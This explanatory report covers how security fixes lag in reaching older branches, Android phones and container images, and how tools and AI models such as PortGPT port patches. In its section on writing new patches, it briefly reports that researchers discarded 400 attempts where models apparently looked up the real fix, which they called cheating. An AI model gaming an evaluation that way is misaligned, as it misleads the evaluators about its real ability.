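The three delays are measured from different starting points, so they aren't directly comparable. The container measurement can start before a fix exists, while the Android measurement starts with the fix, sometimes long before anyone recognizes that the bug was a vulnerability.

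### Release branches of one project

Porting a fix to an older branch of the same project took an average of 40.46 days in the 2022 study, even though the same people usually look after all of a project's branches, which should make them the easiest copies to fix. The study attributes the delay to the manual work involved.

That average can only include fixes that arrived. When the researchers looked, more than 80% of the pairs of one CVE and one affected branch had no fix. Of the unpatched flaws, 47.39% had a severity score above 7 out of 10. Some of the branches may have been past their end of life, in which case nobody had promised to fix them, but anyone still running those versions was exposed.

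In 2026, Roi Nisimi of Orca Security searched for vulnerabilities that maintainers had fixed on the main branch without copying the commit to the latest release. He calls such an omission a backport gap and published the research as *Fixed on Main, Vulnerable in Release*. Bressers (2026), who interviewed him in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says that this kind of search used to be very hard and is now very easy. Nisimi scans public projects continuously and sends the results to a chat channel.

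His most valuable clue was a commit message that cited a GitHub security advisory, which an ordinary text search can find. A language model would be more useful for commits that have no such reference, where someone has to work out from the code whether a change fixes a vulnerability.

Nisimi told Bressers that his search returned thousands of results, but many may be wrong. In the test of four clone detectors by Tan and colleagues, about three-quarters of the warnings were false. If Nisimi's search did no better, 3,000 results would contain about 700 real gaps. A search on a given day also can't distinguish a fix that maintainers forgot to backport from one that will ship next week. In mid-November, for example, 41 of the fixes from the MDASH pilot were waiting for a release. Orca Security also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a security platform to companies that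 worry about such problems.

Bressers suggested that the gaps might occur because maintainers don't realize they have fixed a security flaw, forget to backport the fix, or fix the flaw quietly and plan to backport later. Nisimi replied that in his experience maintainers know when they are fixing a security flaw, because the commit usually cites an advisory. But he found his most serious cases by searching for those citations, so his sample probably includes too few fixes that nobody recognized as security fixes. Ruby's double-free fix took at least 302 days to reach the 3.4 and 3.3 series and had no CVE for most of that time, so a search for advisory numbers would have missed it.

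Nisimi mainly blames a lack of reliable automation. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so many projects still backport fixes by hand. Small teams would rather spend their time on features. Some projects have a label that is supposed to trigger a backport, but the maintainers never use it or it doesn't work properly. Better automation should help here because the maintainers already know about the flaw and have written the fix.

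### From mainline Linux to a phone

An Android phone's kernel is several copies removed from the original Linux kernel. Fixes for Linux usually appear first in mainline, the branch where developers build the newest kernel. Kernel developers then copy selected fixes to long-term support (LTS) branches, which they maintain for several years. Google builds Android's common kernel from an LTS branch and adds changes for mobile devices. Chip makers such as Qualcomm adapt the common kernel to their hardware and keep separate branches for particular chips and Android versions. Phone makers start from the branch for their chip and may add their own changes.

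Linux, Google and Qualcomm publish their Git histories, so Zhang and colleagues had exact dates for the early steps. Most phone makers publish only compiled firmware and occasional snapshots of source code. For these, the researchers used a test that detects whether a patch is present. It was over 96% accurate on average for nine kernels they could check against source code. They usually had one firmware image per phone per month, so their dates for when patches arrived can be a few weeks off.

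| Step | Delay for flaws that began in Linux |
|---|---|
| Mainline to LTS branch | 100 days or more for 5% to 25% of fixes, depending on the kernel version |
| LTS branch to Android common kernel | More than half arrive on the same day or earlier |
| Android common kernel to Qualcomm's main branch | Noticeably slower, though 5% to 20% reach Qualcomm first |
| Qualcomm's main branch to a chip's branch | For kernel 4.4, 100 days or more for about 80% of fixes |
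| Chip's branch to phone | Varies, because phone makers can also get fixes through Google |

Fixes move quickly from LTS to Android partly because Greg Kroah-Hartman helps maintain both. Google's engineers also take some fixes straight from mainline. The worst bottleneck in the upstream part of the chain was inside Qualcomm, between its main branch and the branches for individual chips. Most Linux fixes were more than 100 days old when they reached the chip branches, and about 15% were at least 300 days old.

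Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the delay to downstream teams not knowing which upstream changes are security fixes. A team that merges all of upstream's recent changes gets the fixes anyway, but one that cherry-picks a few fixes to keep its product stable has to know which ones matter. Linux developers hold that "a bug is a bug" and by convention don't label security fixes in the public commit log.

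Qualcomm's handling of flaws in its own code supports this explanation. It moved fixes for these flaws from its main branch to its chip branches much faster than it moved Linux fixes, presumably because its staff had analyzed the flaws and knew they were serious. Phone makers then took 100 days or more to adopt 70% to 90% of these fixes.

Fixes for more than half of the Linux flaws took 200 days or more to reach phones after the first public fix. Fixes for high-severity and critical flaws did not arrive sooner than those for moderate ones. Among eight expensive phones released in 2017, Google's Pixel 2 and Sony's Xperia XZ1 received fixes fastest, while the Xiaomi, Oppo and LG models were slowest. Xiaomi's cheaper Redmi 4 stopped getting security fixes in early 2018 but kept getting new firmware until March 2019, so its owners could easily have thought their phones were up to date.

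A long chain can make long delays common even if most fixes pass each step quickly. Suppose a fix has an 80% chance of passing each step in less than 100 days. If the steps are independent, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five without a delay of 100 days or more at any step. Skipping steps improves these odds, so Google and phone makers have a good reason to take urgent fixes directly from mainline.

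### The dates for one kernel flaw

CVE-2019-2215 is a flaw in Binder, the part of Android's kernel that lets programs communicate with one another. It could give an attacker full control of a phone. The first two dates below come from documents reproduced in *The Doom of Device Drivers* (Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues, 2025), and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Date | Event | Days after mainline fix |
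|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2017 | Google's automated bug finder, syzbot, reports the crash | −61 |
| January 5, 2018 | An Android developer writes a patch | −27 |
| February 1, 2018 | The fix enters mainline Linux | 0 |
| February 6, 2018 | Google copies it to the Android common kernel, version 4.4 | 5 |
| March 7, 2018 | Qualcomm merges it into a chip branch for Android 9 | 34 |
| September 26, 2019 | Google's Project Zero warns the Android team about the flaw | 602 |
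| October 5, 2019 | Android's security bulletin announces the flaw | 611 |
| October 7, 2019 | Linux developers copy the fix to the 4.4 LTS branch | 613 |
| January 22, 2020 | Qualcomm's Android 8 branch for the same chip reaches end of life without the fix | 720 |

The fix passed through Google and into Qualcomm's Android 9 branch in just over a month, because Qualcomm was still merging all of Google's changes into that branch. For the Android 8 branch, someone at Qualcomm would have had to pick out the commit, and they had no obvious reason to do so because the flaw had no CVE number until 2019.

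Samsung's Galaxy S8 used both branches in turn. It was vulnerable on Android 8 and got the fix when Samsung moved it to Android 9, apparently without anyone at Samsung knowing the fix was there. Phones with the same chip that stayed on Android 8 remained vulnerable unless their makers got the fix from somewhere else. Attackers had time to find and use the flaw before most of the companies in the chain knew it was important.

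Users were also exposed during the 61 days before the mainline fix, which don't count as backport lag. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,946 syzbot bugs that kernel developers had fixed. The median time to a fix was 55 days for bugs whose cause was in a different part of the code from the crash, and 33 days for the rest. These figures leave out unfixed bugs, so the true medians are probably longer.

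In the same data, kernel developers ported one three-line fix for a wireless networking component to seven stable versions of Linux. Bai and colleagues also found that at least 4.1% of the fixes repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. A phone maker that cherry-picks the earlier fix but misses the later one has a faulty repair, and a simple search for the original fix would not reveal the problem.

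### Android phones after 2021

Maar and colleagues looked for known flaws in kernel drivers that untrusted apps can reach, including drivers for signal processors, JPEG images and AI hardware. The share of phones with at least one known, unpatched critical flaw ranged from 40% for Vivo to 85.7% for OnePlus, with Samsung at 45.5% and Xiaomi at 67.3%. Some of these samples look small (85.7% could be six phones out of seven), so the company ranking may not be reliable.

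These figures show only how many phones lacked fixes, but Maar and colleagues also found that some patches took more than a year, and that phone makers often fixed a flaw by releasing a new model instead of updating the old one. Phones with one known flaw often had many others. Several of the driver flaws were still unpatched in May 2025. Long delays like those in the 2021 study therefore persisted, though the two studies differ too much to tell whether phone makers had become faster or slower on average.

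Google changed Android's patch schedule in 2025. It had published a security bulletin every month since August 2015 and sent phone makers a private version about 30 days ahead, according to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025). Monthly bulletins now cover only high-risk flaws, such as those attackers are already using, and most other fixes wait for larger bulletins in March, June, September and December. The July 2025 bulletin listed no flaws, August's listed six and September's listed 119.

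The aim is to give phone makers fewer patches to merge and test each month, so they can send out the urgent ones sooner. Android Enterprise, Google's program for business customers, argues that the change doesn't increase the risk from less urgent flaws. Phone makers can ship a fix without waiting for the bulletin to list it at the end of the quarter.

Phone makers now get several months' notice of the quarterly fixes. The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused fork of Android, warn that this gives the details more time to leak. Android Authority calls the risk hypothetical but notes that tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the private bulletins.

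The new schedule's harm to community-built forks is more certain. Google now releases the source code for its monthly fixes only once a quarter, so most of these forks can no longer ship monthly updates. In its bulletin for March 2026, a month with a quarterly release, the Android Open Source Project (2026) promised the source code within 48 hours. Maintainers who need a fix from an April update may have to wait until June for the code, even if they could apply it in an afternoon.

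The schedule also affects how researchers should measure lag. Suppose Google finishes a fix on September 10 and publishes it on December 7, and a phone maker ships it on December 17. The lag since publication is 10 days, but users got the fix 98 days after it was finished. Longer secrecy can make phone makers look faster without protecting anyone sooner. For flaws that began in Linux, the fix is usually already public in mainline, so delaying the bulletin doesn't hide it from attackers.

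### How a fix gets stuck between container images

Developers normally build a container image on top of a base image, which supplies the operating system or a programming language. The base image may have a base of its own. Developers refer to images by tags such as `debian:bullseye-slim`, and maintainers can point a tag at a newer image whenever they rebuild.

Tekin and colleagues studied Docker Official Images, a curated collection that includes Debian, Python and nginx. When a base image changes, an automated system rebuilds the images that depend on it. If that doesn't happen, the maintainers of a dependent image can switch to a newer base tag, or keep the base and update the faulty package themselves. The table gives the results for flaws inherited from a base image.

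| How the fix arrived | Share of inherited flaws | Median delay after the new base was available |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rebuild on the updated base | 63.8% | 1 day |
| Maintainers switched to a newer base tag | 4.5% | 74 days |
| Maintainers updated the package themselves | 3.3% | Not applicable |
| No fix by the end of the study | 28.4% | Not applicable |

The two delays cover all updates to base images, including those with no security fix. Switching to a newer tag takes longer because it can break the application. Maintainers later reversed 774 of the 20,461 switches, sometimes because the application didn't work with the new base.

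Only 22% of inherited flaws were gone 30 days after disclosure, even though rebuilds took one day. That day is counted from the release of a new base image, not from the flaw's disclosure, so most of the delay must come before the base image contains the fix. Some of the delay is deliberate, since distributions often postpone fixes for minor flaws. The University of Maryland's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* describes the remaining 78% as patchable, but many of these flaws may not have had a fix available for the full 30 days.

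Some fixes never arrive because a base tag has reached end of life. Its maintainers stop publishing new images under the tag, but the last one remains available, so the automated system can keep rebuilding dependent images on it without an error. The rebuilt images have recent dates but still contain the old base's flaws. Tekin and colleagues attribute 11% of inherited flaws to this problem. After a base tag reached end of life, the flaws stayed in dependent images for a median of 168 more days and an average of 303. Maintainers fixed fewer than 1% of these flaws.

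The database OrientDB provides an example with a happier ending. Its image `orientdb:2.2.37-spatial` was at the end of a chain of four:

Debian base image → OpenJDK image (for running Java programs) → standard OrientDB image → spatial OrientDB image

CVE-2021-46828, made public on July 20, 2022, allowed a remote attacker to disable a service through a library in the Debian image. The OpenJDK tag reached end of life on August 2, before a fix was available. Debian's image got the fix on August 23, but nobody was updating the OpenJDK image anymore, so it didn't get the fix. Both OrientDB images received it on September 15, when OrientDB's maintainers switched from the OpenJDK image to a different Java image.

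The last image was vulnerable for 57 days after disclosure. Debian accounted for the first 34 days and the broken link for the other 23. With a working OpenJDK tag, three automatic rebuilds at the usual speed would have taken about three days. The maintainers of the last image had little chance of noticing the problem, because they built on a different tag from the one that had reached end of life.

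CentOS 7, a Linux distribution, caused a longer delay. Its image was last updated on September 15, 2021, but the project didn't publish a deprecation notice until September 29, 2022. An image for the programming language Swift built on it kept one flaw for 441 days after disclosure. Sixty-nine tags from seven applications depended on the old CentOS image, and their maintainers kept rebuilding them for an average of 187 days.

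Fixes fail to get through more often when the chain of container images is longer. A flaw inherited from the image directly below had a 10% chance of getting stuck on a base image that had reached end of life. The chance rose to 14% for a flaw from two levels down and 23% for one from at least three levels down.

People also disagree about who should fix delayed updates. The researchers read 54 GitHub discussions about such delays, and in half of them the maintainers said they were waiting for the base image to change. In nine others, they suggested that users install an available fix themselves. Flaws from the most specific base tags got automatic fixes at a rate about 35% lower than those from the most general tags, so a developer who chooses a very precise version for stability may miss updates.

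Publishing an attack didn't speed up fixes. For the 184 CVEs with a public demonstration of an attack, only 5.4% of cases were fixed within 30 days.

### How far to trust the container figures

Many flaws were still open when the data ended in July 2024, and others were in images that had reached end of life. Averaging only the completed repairs would have left these flaws out, which is the same mistake as reading 40 days as the typical lag for release branches. The researchers instead used survival analysis, a method from medical research that can include flaws that haven't been fixed, just as it includes patients who are still alive when a study ends.

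Most of the study's results treat an image's end of life as a separate outcome that prevents a fix. The medians by severity come from a simpler calculation, which assumes that flaws in discontinued images could still get fixed at the normal rate. By the study's own reasoning, this makes the flaws' lifespans look too short, so the true median for critical flaws is probably longer than 134.5 days.

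Official images are also better maintained than most. In a one-month comparison, they received an average of 2.5 updates, compared with 1.1 for 16 popular unofficial images. The unofficial images contained an average of 1,446 known flaws, compared with 418 in the official ones. The measured delay also ends when a repaired image is available for download, but users stay exposed until they replace their running containers.

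As with copied functions, however, a flaw in an image may be harmless if the application never runs the faulty program. Tekin and colleagues count these flaws because an operator might run the program later, for example to compress a backup. Their figures are therefore good evidence of how slowly fixes reach images, but they overstate how often an attacker could break in.

### Lag since the surge in AI-found bugs

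None of the three main studies can show whether AI has changed the lag, because their data end too early, but the container data provide a baseline. The share of inherited flaws that automatic rebuilds fixed within a year rose from about 56% in the 2021–2022 group to about 64% in the 2023–2024 group. The share fixed within 30 days stayed between 15% and 22% over the six years.

Android's bulletins suggest that phone makers' workload has become less predictable. Google fixed 25 vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*), although November wasn't a month for large bulletins under the 2025 plan. In December, it fixed 85 in its quarterly Android 17 release (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE*).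 AI-found bugs may have contributed to the November total, but bulletin counts don't show who found the flaws or when phones received the fixes.

Nisimi's thousands of results are recent, but they also don't show whether maintainers have become slower to backport fixes. People may be finding more backport gaps because AI makes them easier to find.

A delay in delivering a fix can become more dangerous even if it gets no longer. According to the University of Maryland, AI is helping attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner. If attackers once needed 60 days to build a working attack and now need five, a copy fixed on day 57 would once have been patched three days before the attack was ready but would now be exposed for 52 days.

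Averaging the lag only for copies that have already received a fix would make autumn 2026 look faster than earlier years, even if nothing had improved. On December 5, for example, a fix published on October 1 can have a recorded lag of at most 65 days, because any copy that takes longer hasn't received it yet. A fair comparison would include the copies still waiting, and compare the share of all copies that had the fix after the same number of days in each year.

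## How well tools and AI models port fixes

Much of the delay between fixing upstream code and fixing its copies comes from porting fixes by hand. But whoever ports a fix has a big advantage over its original author, who had to find the cause of the flaw and a repair that works upstream. The remaining job is to make the same repair in code that looks different.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, divide this job into three stages: locating the place in the old code where the fix belongs, transforming the fix to suit that code, and validating the result. In Tern, the fix was one line, `if (width > 4096) return;`. Suppose that a hard fork has this function instead:

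```c
/* In a hard fork of Tern */
void load_line(Picture *pic, uint8_t *src) {
    uint8_t buf[1024];
    unsigned w = pic->width;
    memcpy(buf, src, w);
    draw(buf, w);
}
```

Git can't place the new line because the function and the lines around it have changed. A better tool could match the two functions, insert the check and change `width` to `w`. The result, `if (w > 4096) return;`, would compile and look like upstream's fix, but the fork would still be vulnerable because its buffer holds only 1,024 bytes. Testing with an image 5,000 bytes wide would miss the mistake, since that width exceeds both limits and the check would reject it. Only a width between 1,025 and 4,096 bytes would reveal it.

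Researchers sort ports into four types by how much the fix has to change:

| Type of port | What changes | Example with Tern |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (Type I) | Nothing | A recent fork takes the line as it is |
| Relocated (Type II) | Only the file or the position in it | The function is now in another file |
| Renamed (Type III) | Names of variables, functions and so on | `width` becomes `w` |
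| Restructured (Type IV) | The logic or structure of the fix | The old code needs extra lines to reject an image safely |

Most of the ports that developers make are easy. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) examined 619 backported security fixes in Python, Java and JavaScript packages. About 48% needed no changes, 26% only had to be applied at a different location in the code, and 22% needed changes to their logic or structure. Restructured fixes arrived an average of 10.2 days after the original, compared with 3.5 days for identical ones. These figures leave out ports that nobody attempted, and developers are probably most likely to skip the hard ones.

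### Four tools from before PortGPT

FixMorph and TSBPort don't use a language model. FixMorph, built for the Linux kernel, converts both versions of the code into syntax trees and compares the trees instead of the text, so it can match a function whose names have changed and adjust the fix accordingly. But *PortGPT* (2025) shows that FixMorph can make the buffer-size mistake described above, because it doesn't analyze what a check is for.

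TSBPort also works out which statements depend on each other and assigns each part of the fix to a template, such as adding a safety check or changing a function's arguments. This lets it adjust the fix for a smaller buffer in a simple case. It fails if the program allocates the buffer while running, because none of its templates covers that.

PPatHF and Mystique use small language models further trained for the task. PPatHF, which is for hard forks, removes code unrelated to the patch from each function, then prompts the model StarCoder to make the change. Its developers tested it on 310 patches from the text editor Vim that belonged in Vim's fork Neovim. Mystique picks out the statements related to the flaw and its fix and uses them to guide CodeLlama-13B. Both tools handle one function at a time, and somebody has to identify the right function first.

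### How the PortGPT agent works

PortGPT can search for the right place itself. It is an agent, which means that a language model chooses which tools to use and reacts to the results. Its developers mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It works as follows:

1. Split the upstream patch into hunks, which are its separate blocks of changed lines.
2. Try each hunk on the old code as it is, and give the model a list of places where it might belong.
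3. Let the model read the old code, look up where it defines a function or variable, and check how the relevant lines have changed or moved since the two versions split.
4. Apply the model's adapted hunk. If it doesn't fit, show the model which lines differ and let it try again. After three such failures, correct the surrounding lines automatically.
5. Combine the hunks and compile the program. If that fails, give the model a short version of the error so it can revise the patch.
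6. If a demonstration attack and tests are available, run them on the result.

CVE-2022-32250, a memory flaw in Linux, shows how code history can help a model port a fix. The fix didn't apply to the 5.4 stable branch, and kernel developers asked for a volunteer to port it. One of its two hunks changed a function that didn't exist in 5.4. PortGPT's history tool traced that function to ten lines in a different file, so the model applied the hunk there.

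Compiling helped the model port the fix for another Linux flaw, CVE-2023-52752. The first draft used a lock and a status field that the old version didn't have. After seeing the error, the model searched the old code and found a field with a similar name and a comment identifying the lock that protected it. In a later test, however, PortGPT ported this fix to only one of three Ubuntu releases.

PortGPT's developers reported that it succeeded on 89.2% of 1,815 cases from earlier studies and 62.3% of 146 harder ones. Without the compiling step, it succeeded on 50.0% of the harder cases. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 raised the number of successes on those cases only from 91 to 92. With Llama 3.3, which often used the tools incorrectly, the number fell to 24.

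### Five tools on the same 1,234 cases

Each tool's developers chose their own cases and their own definition of success, so nobody could compare the results directly. Yang and colleagues collected 1,234 cases in C and C++ to test the tools under the same rules. They took 600 from earlier studies and gathered 634 new ones from 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in its training data.

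For each case, they compared the tool's patch with the one developers had used. A patch passed if the resulting code was identical apart from comments and spacing. Otherwise, it had to make very similar changes in nearly the same places and then pass a manual review. A port counted as a success only if every function in it passed.

The tools did worse on the 600 older cases than their developers had reported:

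| Tool | Language model | Success reported by its developers | Success under common rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMorph | None | 75.1% | 28.1% |
| TSBPort | None | 87.6% | 75.8% |
| PPatHF | StarCoder | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Mystique | CodeLlama-13B | 92.4% | 14.7% |
| PortGPT | GPT-4o | 89.2% | 80.5% |

Some tools could run only on part of the set, so the last column isn't a strict ranking. On the 634 new cases, TSBPort's success rate fell to about 22%, while PortGPT's fell to 66%. TSBPort's templates come from Linux patches, which may explain why it did so much worse on code from 80 repositories.

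The next table divides the new cases by type. It leaves out FixMorph, which the researchers could set up only for the Linux kernel.

| Type of port | Cases | TSBPort | Mystique | PPatHF | PortGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 162 | 35.8% | 32.7% | 29.0% | 85.2% |
| Relocated | 297 | 21.2% | 21.2% | 15.2% | 74.4% |
| Renamed | 79 | 7.6% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 49.4% |
| Restructured | 96 | 10.4% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 24.0% |

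PortGPT failed on about one in seven fixes that needed no changes. A maintainer should therefore try an ordinary cherry-pick first and use an agent only when that fails. PortGPT also did worse on larger patches, succeeding on 74.1% of those that changed a single file but only 26.3% of those that changed more than five files. None of the tools ported a patch with more than 500 changed lines.

PortGPT succeeded on 62.7% of ports between separate repositories, such as an original and its fork. The rate would probably be lower for neglected forks. The researchers found these cases by searching for commits that developers had labeled as backports or cherry-picks, so the forks' developers were already following upstream. Only 22% of the cases needed renaming or restructuring, and fixes for a fork that has diverged as far as PANDA would probably need such changes more often.

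### Porting a Linux change to GrapheneOS

In one case, PortGPT failed to port a change to io_uring, the part of Linux that lets programs read and write data without waiting for each operation to finish. The change added an option that controls whether Linux marks a program as waiting for input or output. It doesn't appear to be a security fix, but security fixes can have the same problem.

Linux's developers added the option to an existing structure called `ext_arg` and changed the relevant functions to pass that structure along. The older kernel in GrapheneOS had no such structure. Its developers had to pass the option separately through a chain of four functions. The final check looks almost the same in both versions:

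```c
/* Linux: the option is inside a structure */
if (ext_arg->iowait && current_pending_io())
    current->in_iowait = 1;

/* GrapheneOS: the option is a separate value */
if (iowait && current_pending_io())
    current->in_iowait = 1;
```

A tool that ported only these lines would produce code that doesn't compile, because nothing would supply `iowait`. PortGPT ported even less, leaving out all eight hunks that should have changed functions. It wrote only two hunks, both for the header files, which declare names and values for the rest of the program. One of the values was wrong.

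Incomplete ports like this were common. Yang and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts by the tools to port renamed or restructured fixes. In 39% of them, the tool made only some of the changes that had to be made together. In another 45%, the patch was empty, malformed, in the wrong place or full of unrelated edits. Fewer than 7% used a name that existed in both versions but meant something different. These errors are dangerous because the code compiles but does the wrong thing.

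### Testing ports by running them

Comparing a port with the developers' own patch can give the wrong answer about whether the port works. Two developers can fix the same flaw in different ways, so a good port may differ from the patch. A port can also match the expected code and still fail when somebody builds and runs the program.

To check this, Yang and colleagues ran the patches for 45 of the 634 new cases. Each case had a demonstration attack that worked on the vulnerable version and a test from the project's developers. A port passed if it stopped the attack and the test succeeded.

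PortGPT passed 36 of the 45 cases (80%). SWE-agent, a general coding agent, passed 17, Mystique and PPatHF passed 13 each, and TSBPort passed 7. PortGPT and SWE-agent both used GPT-4o, so the gap between them suggests that PortGPT's specialized tools matter.

Of the 12 restructured fixes in this group, PortGPT exactly matched the developers' code in two but passed the tests in six, so an exact comparison would have rejected four working ports. PortGPT also had 36 successes out of 45 under the more flexible comparison with manual review, the same total as in the tests, but the two methods disagreed on two ports. One passed the review and failed when the researchers ran it, while the other did the opposite.

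The difference between PortGPT's 50% and 24.0% success rates on restructured fixes comes mainly from the choice of cases, so the higher rate shouldn't replace the lower one. The flexible comparison also gave it six out of 12 on the cases behind the 50% rate. The researchers could include only programs they could still build and attack, and fixes for these may be easier to port. Many forks lack such tests, so their maintainers couldn't check a port this way without writing some.

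Yang and colleagues also let a model revise PortGPT's failed patches using the errors from these tests. After up to four rounds, successes rose from 36 to 37.

### Python, Java and JavaScript

BackportBench also tests ports by running them, but its 202 tasks come from 12 packages in Python, Java and JavaScript. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, did best, completing 70.8% of the tasks. It completed 91.1% of those in Python, 46.3% in Java and 43.5% in JavaScript.

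Its success rate on restructured fixes was 62.5%, far above PortGPT's 24.0% in C and C++. Outside Java, it completed 15 of the 19 restructured tasks. The newer model may explain part of the gap, but the tests also differ in programming language and in what counts as success. Zhong and colleagues warn that many of the fixes were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorized some of them.

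A port needs more than a security test. In 29 of Mystique's 39 failures in Java, the patch passed the tests for the vulnerability but broke something that had worked before. Zhong and colleagues think this happened because Mystique handles each function separately and can't take the rest of the program into account.

All these porting results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at finding vulnerabilities, as the CyberGym scores show, and probably at porting fixes too. But PortGPT's results with GPT-4o and GPT-5 show that a newer model doesn't always help, at least with the same tools.

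### Moving a fork onto newer code

A fork's maintainers can also adapt their own changes to upstream's newest version, which gives them all of upstream's fixes at once. In *MIGGPT*, Dang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a tool to do this for changes that developers maintain outside the official Linux kernel. They found that language models had trouble understanding incomplete code and finding where a change belonged.

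In *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (November 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested newer models on a related task. They gave DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol old Linux drivers to adapt to a newer kernel. The models could read the new kernel's code but couldn't see how developers had updated these or any other drivers. This makes the task harder than porting a known fix, which comes with an example of the right change.

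In 134 of the 316 tasks, the old driver no longer compiled. The three models produced a driver that compiled in 78% to 82% of these tasks, but the result was equivalent to the developers' version in only 33% to 41%. In the other 182 tasks, the old driver still compiled, but kernel developers recommended a newer approach. All three models matched the developers' version in only about 3% of these.

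The models did so badly on the second group partly because they had no error message to indicate what to change. Security fixes have the same problem. A vulnerable program normally compiles without the fix, so a successful build doesn't show whether a port has fixed the vulnerability.

A strict comparison also counts some good patches as failures, so the researchers reviewed DeepSeek's patches by hand. Of the 162 that compiled, 59 were identical to the developers' version and reviewers accepted another 49. The other 54 introduced a bug, were incomplete or missed the intended change.

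People make similar mistakes with older tools. In 2016, a developer used an automated rule to update seven Linux drivers for LED lights. All seven compiled, but four now let the kernel use memory after freeing it. These bugs went unfixed for more than four years.

### Why writing a new patch is harder

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), a study in which ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for six serious vulnerabilities, including flaws in Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explained in Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they chose flaws less than two months old so that the models wouldn't remember the answers. They also chose flaws whose fixes required changes in several places.

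The models made 6,480 attempts. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the 6,080 that the researchers counted:

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and broke nothing | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

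More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code without making that code safe. For a flaw in Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, the models often tried to neutralize certain characters in the user's input, but an attacker might still get past that with different characters. The correct fix was to replace the component that ran the input as code.

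The researchers threw out, as cheating, 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Someone porting a fix already has the real one to work from, so the 53.9% figure doesn't estimate how often AI-written ports fail. Even when the researchers gave the models accurate advice about the flaw and its repair, they didn't give them the finished patch. Only 31% of the patches written with that advice were fully successful, compared with 15% of those written with wrong advice.

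The percentages are also uncertain. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a very hostile blog post, cites the full paper as saying that the same two models graded the patches, and that their grades agreed with the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time. The study also didn't compare the models with human developers. 1Password has since added that its settings may have limited what the models could do. Still, the errors the blog describes made the patches look better than they were, so correcting them wouldn't improve the models' results.

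One of these errors was a small mistake in the Linux maintainers' first fix for the flaw known as Copy Fail. The maintainers corrected it in the next commit, but the graders used the first fix as the right answer, and 248 of the AI-written patches contained the same mistake. The error matters for porting because anyone who ports only the first commit also copies the mistake.

Official fixes can also be incomplete. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes a flaw in the data-integration software InLong that let users take unauthorized actions. Developers fixed the flaw reported in 2023 but missed the same problem in a function called `forceDelete`. Some AI-written patches fixed both. An exact port of the official fix would have left `forceDelete` vulnerable, so there is some value in having a model look for related flaws while it ports a fix.

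### Who reviews and tests the result?

PortGPT's developers tell users to treat its patches as suggestions and review them by hand. In its response to the 1Password study, Anthropic also recommended keeping experts as the final reviewers for now, and checking patches by running the code instead of inspecting it.

The reviewer of a ported fix needs to know both the flaw and the copy. Upstream's developers understand why the fix works but may never have seen the fork. The fork's maintainers should do the final testing because they know what their users rely on. They often know little about the flaw, so upstream should explain the fix if it has time.

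They should run the original attack before and after applying the port, then try variations, such as the 2,000-byte image that would expose the bad check in the Tern fork. They also need to run the older tests to check that everything else still works. Even this may not be enough for a kernel. Bai and colleagues point out that Linux relies on many rules that no test suite records, such as the order in which code must take locks.

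It's also unclear how well people spot bad patches. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged eight AI-written patches. The researchers had already discarded patches that failed their checks, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers would accept a bad one.

Review largely determines how much time these tools save, because writing the draft is so cheap. In the tests by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, PortGPT took an average of 2.2 minutes and $0.38 per case. If a person needs r hours to check a draft and h hours to port the fix by hand, and the tool succeeds with probability p, the average time per fix is

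r + (1 − p) × h.

If a maintainer checks each patch a tool produces and ports the fix by hand when the patch is wrong, the tool saves time on average only if its success rate is greater than the checking time divided by the time to port by hand. Suppose that checking takes one hour and porting by hand takes four. At PortGPT's overall success rate of 66%, the average is about 2.4 hours per fix. At its 24.0% rate for restructured fixes, the average is 4.04 hours, slightly longer than porting by hand without the tool.

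The hypothetical fork from the section on the 2026 surge received 30 fixes a month, but its maintainers could port only 15, which took them 60 hours at four hours each. With PortGPT, they could port about 25 in the same time, and the backlog would grow by five a month instead of 15. This assumes that they catch every bad draft and that the fork's fixes are no harder than those in the test.

### AI in the Linux kernel's stable branches

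Linux maintainers have reviewed and merged all nine security fixes that PortGPT, an AI tool, ported to the 6.1 stable branch. These nine were among 18 fixes PortGPT's developers found that had failed to apply to the branch and that nobody had adapted by hand. Of the other nine, seven failed because the code's structure had changed too much, and two applied without any changes but broke something else.

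These nine fixes are good evidence that AI can close real gaps, because nobody else had ported them. But the researchers chose the fixes and submitted the results, so this was an experiment, not part of the kernel's routine. They also tested PortGPT on 16 ports to older Ubuntu releases and succeeded with ten, but that doesn't mean Ubuntu uses the tool.

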